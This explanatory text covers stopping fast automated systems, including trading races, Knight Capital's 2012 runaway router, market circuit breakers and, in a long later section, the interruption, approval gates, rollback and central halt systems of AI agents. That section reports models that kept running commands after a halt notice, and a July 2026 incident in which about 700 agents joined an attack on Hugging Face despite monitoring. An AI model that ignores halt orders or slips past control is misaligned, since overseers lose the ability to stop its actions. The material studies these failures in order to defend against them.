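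Ordinary market data omit failed messages, which made these races hard to measure. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, too close together for the second to be reacting to the first. A race also had to include at least one success, one failure and one attempt to trade.

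The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races between trading messages a day, or about one a minute. The first successful message typically beat the first failed one by 46 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first but passed through a slower gateway. A person who needs a quarter of a second to click a button takes more than 5,000 times as long as the typical margin, so people can only write the rules for cancelling orders beforehand.

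Cancellations won about 10% of the races, roughly in proportion to their share of the messages. In the first 500 microseconds, the average race drew 3.07 attempts to trade and 0.40 cancellations, so cancellations made up about 12% of the messages. Firms trying to cancel mostly lost because several rivals were trying to trade against the same offer, so the 10% figure doesn't show that the exchange handles cancellations more slowly. It also isn't the success rate for all cancellations, because withdrawing an offer nobody else wants doesn't count as a race.

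Slower firms, those outside the six that won the most races, supplied 58% of the offers that others traded against in races but made only about 20% of the successful cancellations. Many of their cancellations presumably arrived too late to count as part of the race.

The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Firms that post offers have to charge everyone slightly more to cover what they lose when they cancel too late. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the global figure from one exchange, and their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

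One proposed remedy is to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions. An exchange would collect messages for a short interval, remove the cancelled orders and then match the rest together. A cancellation that arrived 10 microseconds after a purchase would still work if both fell within the same interval.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software began sending unintended orders, and staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

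The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's full order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

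From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders with the reused setting then reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter.

While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second on average. The 4 million figure refers to completed trades in the settlement, but to orders in the SEC's announcement of the case (SEC, 2013). In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

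Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the reused setting now activated it there too, and the router sent even more orders.

Undoing the latest change is often sensible when software fails just after an update. Here the decision rested on a false belief about what the servers would do without the new code, much like the mode confusion that misled pilots. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause. It would also have interrupted legitimate orders, since the router carried about 1% of trading in American listed shares. But the loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of delay.

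Even disconnecting the system immediately couldn't have reversed the completed trades. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It could only offset these positions by making the opposite trades at whatever prices it could get.

### The missing limits

The router didn't check the orders it sent against the customer orders it received. Such a check could have blocked the first excess order. Knight capped the price of some orders, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

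Knight also didn't automatically enforce the $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares. The positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, and would have passed the limit in about a second if they had grown at a steady pace. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Some of the firm's other trading strategies already had an automatic shutdown.

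The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, more than a year before Knight's loss. It requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders directly to American markets. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. These controls must act before an order enters the market, so monitoring losses afterwards isn't enough.

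Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year. SEC staff guidance says the controls should generally be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, which keeps a customer from switching them off. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires that surveillance staff receive reports immediately after trades.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule. The SEC criticised Knight's earlier reviews for mostly listing existing controls and checking that they worked, instead of asking how the router might malfunction.

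Automatic limits can also block a large but legitimate trade, so firms sometimes raise them temporarily. If nobody lowers them again, protection stays weaker. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, includes checking the controls that restore raised limits and testing whether orders that cross a threshold are blocked.

### Pausing a security or a whole market

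On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Futures on the S&P 500 index, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a set price on a later date, had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading in these futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

The five-second pause was long enough for trading programs to send new offers to buy, but too short for most people to decide anything. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though we cannot know what would have happened without it. Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling for several minutes, some to one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from recent levels.

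Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual securities. On August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Asian markets, these pauses stopped trading in 471 American stocks and exchange-traded funds a total of 1,278 times. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and dealers keep its price close to the value of the basket by trading both. When some of the shares stopped trading, dealers struggled to value the fund and many withdrew, which pushed the prices of some funds far below the value of their holdings.

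China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes when a major index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on January 7. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were partly judging their own system. According to MIT Sloan, the economist Hui Chen questioned whether so many pauses were necessary when the economy was suffering a real shock.

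On November 6, 2026, South Korea's stock exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, three minutes after the market opened (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). Trading stops for 20 minutes if the index falls 8% or 15%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026).

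| Date | Market | Fall at the first pause | What happened after trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2016 | China | 5% | Fell to the 7% limit within about seven minutes |
| January 7, 2016 | China | 5% | Fell to the 7% limit within about two minutes |
| March 9, 2020 | United States | 7% | Closed 7.6% down |
| March 12, 2020 | United States | 7% | Closed 9.5% down |
| March 16, 2020 | United States | 7% | Closed 12.0% down |
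| March 18, 2020 | United States | 7% | Closed 5.2% down |
| July 28, 2026 | South Korea (KOSPI) | 8% | Closed 10.8% down |
| October 15, 2026 | South Korea (KOSDAQ) | 8% | Closed just over 7% down |

The KOSPI, South Korea's main index, lost another 3% after the July 28 halt, according to the closing figures in Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026). Trading stopped again the next day. In October, the KOSDAQ, an index of mostly smaller companies, was up about 5% on the afternoon after its halt, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

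These outcomes don't show whether the halts worked, because exchanges halt trading on the worst days, when prices might have fallen as far or further without a pause. A pause can help when prices have dropped because buyers are briefly absent, but it gives investors little reason to pay more if the companies really are worth less.

South Korea also uses a narrower stop called a *sidecar*, which suspends orders from program trading for five minutes but lets ordinary orders continue. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that sidecars had been triggered on the KOSPI 49 times in 2026 by September 23, compared with 26 times during 2008. On July 28 and 29, prices kept falling after sidecars took effect, until the circuit breaker halted all trading. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the United States abandoned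 sidecars in 1999 after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell before it begins to avoid being stuck with their shares. Their selling can push prices towards the threshold and trigger the halt, a pattern economists call the *magnet effect*.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about a stock's prospects. Optimists borrow to buy more of it. While the market is open, they can sell as the price falls and repay their loans. During a halt they can't, and the stock may be worth much less when trading resumes.

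Before a halt, optimists sell the shares they bought with borrowed money, and pessimists will buy them only at a lower price. When the halt begins, the price reflects only the pessimists' opinion, even if they own little of the market's wealth. Investors expect this, so the price starts to fall as soon as a halt becomes more likely.

An invented example shows why bad news then has a larger effect. Suppose a share would be worth 95 if trading continued and 90 in a halt. If the chance of a halt is 10%, investors will pay about

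0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 90 = 94.5

Now some news lowers both values by 1 and raises the chance of a halt to 40%. The price becomes

0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 89 = 92

News that would have lowered the price by 1 without a circuit breaker has lowered it by 2.5.

Larger price swings also make a halt more likely. Suppose an index is one percentage point above its threshold and moves randomly, with no trend. If its typical move (one standard deviation) over the next ten minutes is half a point, the index has about a 5% chance of reaching the threshold in that time. If the fear of a halt doubles the typical move to one point, the chance rises to about 32%.

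In the model, halts hurt investors who trade to share risk, but can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents another model that also predicts a magnet effect. It proposes triggering halts when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level, and finds that this would reduce the effect.

Data from real markets partly support the theory. Chen and colleagues report that their data fit the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks with individual price ceilings. On one measure, a ceiling's pull on a stock's price was six times as strong once the market index came within 3% of its circuit breaker. That result is based on a small group of stocks, and the study's other measures may give different figures.

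China's experience in 2016 looks like a magnet effect, because prices fell to the second threshold within minutes of reopening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. But prices also fall quickly on bad news when no threshold is near. To isolate the effect, researchers need to compare similar falls with and without a halt approaching, but market-wide halts are too rare for many such comparisons.

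Other markets provide evidence against a strong effect. American prices did not go on to reach the second threshold, at 13%, on any of the four days in March 2020. In a 2007 study of the Spanish stock exchange, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found that prices near a limit were more likely to turn back than to reach it. A stock that hits its limit there goes into a short auction instead of a long halt, so traders have less reason to fear being stuck. The result is therefore compatible with the model by Chen and colleagues.

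### Reopening after a halt

When trading stops, investors lose the prices they use to judge what a security is worth. But they keep receiving news, and may all want to trade as soon as the halt ends. If the exchange resumed normal trading, the first few orders could push the price a long way before others arrived. Many exchanges therefore reopen with an auction, which collects orders for several minutes and matches them at the single price that lets the most shares change hands. In South Korea, a ten-minute auction follows the 20-minute halt.

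An auction works badly if too few people take part. On August 24, 2015, some American funds reopened at prices far below the value of their holdings. As buyers returned, those prices rose so fast that they hit the upper limits and trading stopped again.

Suppose a fund reopens at 82 although its holdings are worth 97, and every rise of 5% causes another five-minute pause. If each auction resumes at the price where trading stopped, the fund pauses at about 86, 90 and 95 before it can reach 97. These pauses keep the price wrong for at least 15 more minutes. American exchanges have since changed their procedure so that if an auction can't match enough orders within its permitted price range, they extend the pause and widen the range.

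The distance to the next threshold also affects how traders behave after a reopening. When trading in China resumed with the index down 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart. If the index moves randomly and its typical move over the next hour is two points, the chance of reaching the second threshold within that hour is about 32% with the Chinese gap and 0.3% with the American one. Prices in China fell faster than this simple calculation suggests, perhaps because traders knew they might have only minutes to sell.

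Short stops can also cause a rush of orders. According to Lee, critics of South Korea's sidecars argue that unfilled orders build up during the five-minute stop and arrive together afterwards. Nobody has established how much this adds to the swings, and the economist Shin Se-don attributes the July falls to an inevitable correction after the market overheated.

Hong Kong avoids the problem of reopening by letting trading continue. If an order would move a major stock too far from its price five minutes earlier, the exchange restricts trading to a band of prices for the next five minutes. But if bad news has made a stock worth less than the bottom of the band, buyers have no reason to pay that much, and sellers may have to wait just as they would in a halt.

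## Stopping AI agents in the middle of a task

Knight's router repeated one mistake at high speed, but an AI agent can make a different mistake at each step because it chooses every action after seeing the result of the last. The agent consists of a language model and a program, called a *harness*, that runs the model in a loop. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools for actions such as searching a database, sending an email or charging a card. The model requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

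The model only produces text and affects the world through its tools. Stopping the loop between two steps can leave work half done, as when an agent has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the replacement. If the harness later resumes from a saved point, it may repeat a step that was already completed. A tool can also keep running after the loop has stopped, because it runs separately from the loop or because a remote service has already accepted the request.

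### Four guarantees

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, ready-made software that supplies the loop and the controls for pausing and stopping it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those controls do what their names imply. Operators would expect four guarantees:

| Control | What an operator expects |
|---|---|
| Approval | No consequential action takes effect while the run waits for a decision |
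| Rejection | A rejected action never takes effect |
| Resumption | Each action takes effect at most once |
| Cancellation or timeout | Nothing more takes effect once the operator has been told that the run has stopped |

An action takes effect at its commit point, for instance when the program hands an email over for delivery. Khan infers the guarantees from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and advice to developers. The frameworks don't formally promise these guarantees, so Khan describes the failures as a mismatch with expectations rather than as bugs.

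### Tests on six frameworks

Each of the main tests was a small fixed workflow, with no language model, that recorded when and how many times a simulated action took effect.

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action after resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
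| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval in advance | No result | Yes, for some tools | Yes, and reports the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that offer approval in advance had what Khan calls a *sibling leak*. Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve a refund and, at the same time, starts sending the customer an email saying that the refund is on its way. The approval request pauses only its own branch of the work, so the email still goes out. Even a manager who rejects the refund immediately can't stop the email, because it is sent before the framework lets anyone answer.

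Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch. Developers using LangGraph can therefore prevent risky actions from taking effect during the pause by placing them after the approval request.

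When LangGraph resumes after pausing for human approval, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning and repeats any actions the step took before the pause. Three other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

Whether cancelling a run stopped a tool depended on how the developer had written the tool. In Python, a tool running in a separate thread kept going after the framework reported that the run was cancelled. The same tool written in an interruptible form stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried it. An operator who presses "cancel" can't see which kind is running. OpenAI's framework addresses a similar problem with deadlines: it doesn't allow them on tools it can't interrupt.

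### How often agents trigger the leak

To test whether real models cause the leak, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none. The risky action leaked every time a model requested it together with another tool call, so the differences between models come from how often they request several tool calls at once.

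The 18% figure is much too high an estimate for ordinary work. Khan chose three tasks already known to produce the pattern, and the test workflow put the approval request on a branch parallel to the risky action. Across a broader set of ten tasks, GPT-4o produced the pattern 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4%.

Batches that mixed lookups with actions needing approval were rarer still in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks written by other researchers. The two models tested there mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o put two consequential actions into the same batch in 9 of its 52 cases. When Khan gave it jobs that called for two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all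 500 runs. Such jobs are common, since τ-bench's reference answers require at least two changes in 45 of 115 retail tasks.

Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly about repeated or misdirected resumptions. None describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. This could be because operators don't notice when it happens, or because it is rare.

### A gate for every action

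A framework that runs actions in parallel can make all of them wait for the approval, let some leak through before it is given, or check each action through a component that tracks the pause. Khan took the third approach with a separate program called SoundGate. It holds any action that needs approval until someone decides, and blocks actions that a person has rejected, that it has already released, or that belong to a cancelled run. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no actions leaked. In τ-bench, it added about a millisecond to each change.

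The gate works only if every tool gets permission from it before acting. Any tool that a developer forgets to connect remains uncontrolled. Khan also tested operating-system rules that block all network connections except those to the gate, so that an unconnected tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. These rules don't cover shared files or communication between programs on the same computer, which need further restrictions.

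The gate recognizes a repeated action by its label, so it treats a retried payment with a new label as a new payment. It also cannot recall an action that it released a moment before the operator cancelled the run.

### Asking an agent to halt

An operator can also tell the agent to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to run a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and running processes. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice to issue no further commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the 40 trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

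Neither model stopped in any trial. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the check. They mentioned the notice every time it arrived as a message, but only after finishing the work, and never mentioned it when it appeared in command output.

Ignoring a notice in command output is partly defensible, because if an agent obeyed every instruction there, anyone able to write to a file it reads could stop it. That doesn't excuse ignoring the message in the conversation. But the check only read information, so continuing did no damage, and the result doesn't show that the models would also have finished deleting a database.

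Both models date from 2024, and other models behave differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials of the same task when the notice appeared in the command output. Timing also matters, since GPT-4o-mini never stopped once it had begun the task but withdrew in all 20 trials when a notice at login told automated agents to stay out.

Munirathinam then had the harness check for the halt notice and end the loop itself. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, with no further actions. When the agents decided for themselves whether to stop, they did so in only 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. The harness's perfect score is unsurprising, because a model can't request another tool once the loop has ended. Still, the mechanism worked with six real models and never triggered by mistake in 60 runs without a halt.

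### Changing the request partway through

Users often want to redirect an agent rather than stop it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. The user interrupts the agent to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. The message arrives 60% of the way through the actions the agent took on the original request.

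The results for added requirements, calculated from the published case counts, were:

| Model | Success without the update | Success with it | Change in actions | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | −1.0 | +138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | +0.8 | +671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 0.0 | +1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | +0.2 | +186 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | +0.4 | +38 |
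| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | −0.5 | +89 |

The update barely changed the number of actions, but Haiku wrote 44% more tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model writes, so their number roughly measures how much it had to work out. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, and allowing up to 30 helped only slightly. Corrections mattered most, since agents that never received them almost always failed, while agents that weren't told a condition had been withdrawn often succeeded.

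The agents in the comparison runs never received the update but were judged on the final request. The comparison therefore shows that agents used the new information, but not how well they would have done if the user had asked for everything at the start. The interruptions also never invalidated work the agent had already done. A user who says "wrong customer" after the agent has issued a refund is harder to handle, because the agent then has to undo the refund.

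If the message arrives while the model is still working out its first action, before it has used any tool, stopping it leaves nothing to undo, though the user may not get a finished answer. Zou and colleagues note that the few earlier studies of interruption used short, simple language tasks rather than work in which actions have lasting consequences.

### Undoing half-finished work

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state, including the conversation so far and its progress through the task. *Rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. Loading a checkpoint rolls back the agent's memory but not the effects of its actions at a bank or in a warehouse, which need separate compensating actions.

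Suppose an agent handles orders for a shop in three steps. It reserves a pair of headphones, charges the customer £80 and asks the warehouse to ship them. What a cancellation requires depends on when it arrives:

| Cancellation arrives | State of the order | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| After the reservation | Headphones reserved, nothing paid | Release the headphones |
| During the payment | Headphones reserved, payment uncertain | Ask the payment service, refund any charge, then release |
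| After the payment | Headphones reserved, £80 paid | Refund the £80, then release |
| After shipping | Parcel on its way, £80 paid | Recall the parcel or arrange a return, then refund |

If the customer cancels just after paying, ending the loop leaves them with neither the headphones nor the £80. The agent should undo its steps in reverse order, starting with the refund. If it released the headphones first and the refund then failed, the shop could sell them to someone else while still holding the customer's money. If the refund succeeds but the release fails, the worst result is that the shop has an unsold pair.

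If the agent resumed from a checkpoint saved just before the payment, it would charge the customer another £80, because its memory would show a reservation but no payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that restored agents can repeat payments in this way. Many payment services prevent duplicates by accepting only one charge for each *idempotency key*, a label attached to the request. A key based on the order number would stay the same, but one derived from the request's wording might change, because the model writes the request afresh each time.

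An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo changes it has made elsewhere. In another case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", messaged somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring a checkpoint would have erased the agent's memory of renaming the account but left the account renamed.

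### Automatic compensation

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into small steps, each with its own compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its software logs every tool call before it starts and again when it finishes or fails. After a failure, it retries the call if the problem looks temporary, then tries an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for each completed action in the log, starting with the latest.

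This requires information about which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and where to find details like the booking reference. Developers can supply these pairs, or else RAC uses a language model to work them out.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it needed to cancel the other two. RAC left no stray bookings in two of three attempts. A rival system that plans the whole task in advance succeeded once, and ordinary agents never did, even with written instructions on how to recover. With a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three attempts. Across three such problems with unexpected failures, RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs with the original model, and the rival succeeded in four. The samples are tiny, and the researchers had to repair the rival's code before they could test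 it.

In these tests, a failed tool triggered the compensation, not a person. A person's cancellation could start the same process, but they may want to keep some of the work, and Perera and colleagues acknowledge that RAC rolls back everything. If a customer cancelled one passenger's flight in a group booking, undoing all the bookings could leave the others without seats.

RAC also treats any tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. This lets it ignore harmless tools, such as one that prints text on a screen, but it would also ignore a tool that sends emails.

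### What compensation cannot reach

A shop can release a reservation and leave almost no trace. A refund reverses a purchase less completely, because the customer may wait days for the money and the shop may lose the card fee. Cancelling a flight can cost money.

Other effects can't be undone at all. Once someone has read an email, the sender can only correct it. Data that an agent deletes without a backup is gone. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it so that the leaked one no longer works, but nobody can make a patient's leaked medical records private again. For actions like these, an override is useful only before the commit point.

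### Stopping one agent in a group

Agents that work together pass results to each other, so stopping the one that made a mistake may not stop the mistake's effects. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart home. A planning agent supplied a faulty schedule, an assistant used it to answer questions and control a lamp, and a third agent ran two other devices without reading the schedule.

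When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule was enough, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule still let 13 faulty lamp commands through. Stopping the planner's whole team protected the lamp but also shut down the assistant, even when the alarm came early and the assistant's answers would have been correct. Blocking every device command also protected the lamp, but it halted the third agent, which had made no errors.

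AirLock records which agents have read which data, so it can trace a mistake and block only the actions affected by that mistake. In the late case, it stopped all the faulty lamp commands and let the third agent continue. Stop commands to the busiest site still took time, at most 2.3 seconds in 99% of cases, while the first lamp command that could still be prevented typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm.

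### How much happens in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers the company's research on models, including training, evaluation and data processing.

OpenAI's Control Room system blocks a stopped job from using the model again. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the servers that run the models check whether a job still has permission each time it requests more output. Because the servers keep a temporary copy of recent permissions, a stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

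The number of actions that agents can take before the stop is

number of agents × 35 ÷ seconds per action

| Time per action | 1 agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 or 4 | 350 | 3,500 |
| 5 seconds | 7 | 700 | 7,000 |
| 1 second | 35 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 0.1 seconds | 350 | 35,000 | 350,000 |

A model seldom makes a new decision every tenth of a second, but it can request ten actions at once or write a program that performs them. Most actions only read or calculate something. If one in a thousand has a lasting outside effect, 1,000 agents each acting every five seconds would cause about seven such effects before the stop. The true number could be higher, because blocking the model's further output doesn't end a program that an agent has already started.

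The 35 seconds start only when someone, or a monitoring system, orders the halt. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. In a July 2026 incident that Zhan and colleagues describe, monitoring flagged unusual activity among OpenAI's agents, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If each agent acts once every five seconds, 700 agents take 4,900 actions in 35 seconds. If people spend ten minutes deciding whether an alert is serious, the same agents take 84,000 actions before the 35 seconds begin.

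If the central system fails, it refuses all requests so that a fault doesn't leave agents unsupervised. But the fault would also interrupt every healthy job that depends on the system, and some of those jobs might be halfway through changing something.

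## Who should prevail when human and machine disagree

Since the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, pilots have had to follow an order from their collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it. This is an exception to the assumption, common among designers and lawmakers, that a person giving an order should prevail over an automated system. Halt orders for AI agents are based on the same assumption.

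The engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation has ten levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts, and at level 10 it ignores people. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, treats level 5 as the highest level at which people have final authority. By this standard, a person who can only veto within a time limit does not have final authority.

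### The argument for final human authority

Supporters of *human-centred automation* hold that a person should always have final authority. They can argue that people know about circumstances the machine can't sense, are accountable for the outcome, and can act in time.

The rejected take-off at Ypsilanti supports the claim that people can notice circumstances a computer misses. The aircraft had passed V1 with both engines working, so a computer that checked only speed and engine power would have continued, but the captain could feel that the nose wasn't rising. People can also lack context. At Nagoya the captain probably never realized how far the autopilot had moved the stabilizer, and a remote worker sees only what a car's cameras send.

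The claim about responsibility starts from fairness, since it seems wrong to blame people for decisions they couldn't change. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett says that humans can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*). But Pritchett also calls humans "poor monitors", who have to wait for something to go wrong and then intervene fast enough. Formal authority doesn't give them that ability. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) warn against blaming an operator who had full authority but too little time to use it. A manufacturer can also take responsibility for a machine's decision, as Cruise did when it recalled its software.

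Whether people can act in time depends on the task. A manager has time to check an agent's draft order, but nobody can cancel a share offer by hand within microseconds. The engineer William Rouse argued in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare when they most need help from automation. Anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the machine could probably do the task without it. In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation that could have helped them. In another, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to use automation, so leaving that decision to the machine is not always better.

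The argument still holds wherever all three claims are true, but these objections rule out a general principle that people should always prevail.

### The argument for machine authority in short windows

The case for machine authority is usually limited to emergencies. It holds only when the human can't act in time, the machine's judgement is reliable in that situation, and the machine's errors do less harm than waiting for a person.

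A person may have little time to respond only because of the system's design. A car that detects obstacles earlier gives its driver more time, and flight crews gain time by making decisions before take-off. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to wait, and if it had waited, the software would probably have corrected its own mistake. Before giving the machine authority, designers should check whether they could give the person more time.

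Reliability in normal operation is weak evidence of reliability in an emergency, when sensors may have failed. On the 737 MAX, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose because of one faulty sensor. If a machine with authority can make such mistakes, the operator has to monitor it constantly, which adds to their work.

Machine errors also vary in the harm they do. Needless braking usually jolts the passengers, while a missile fired at a friendly jet can kill its crew. That risk is one reason American weapons policy calls for human judgement over the use of force. Unlike a driver's mistake, a software error can also recur in every vehicle of a fleet.

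A machine can sometimes intervene without opposing the person's goal. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb as soon as a terrain warning sounded, but they had left the speed brakes extended and hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automation could have prevented the crash by retracting the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust. Pilots would hardly ever want full thrust and extended speed brakes at the same time, so retracting the brakes would have been consistent with their latest intention.

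### An engine failure near V1

Inagaki's model of a rejected take-off compares human and machine authority by expected loss. An alert indicates an engine failure, but the sensor may be wrong. The pilot may mistake a burst tyre or a bird strike for an engine failure, or may hesitate, unsure whether the alert is genuine. The model weights the loss from each wrong or late decision by its probability once the alert has sounded.

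Whether the pilot or the computer should have authority depends on the aircraft's speed. The pilot should have it far below V1, the takeoff decision speed, but the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

A simplified example with invented probabilities and harms shows why. On the 2,500-metre runway used earlier, the aircraft can stop from speeds up to 75 metres per second. Suppose one alert in ten is false. The computer stops the aircraft after every alert, including the false ones. The pilot recognizes every false alert, but in one real failure out of ten hesitates for two seconds before stopping.

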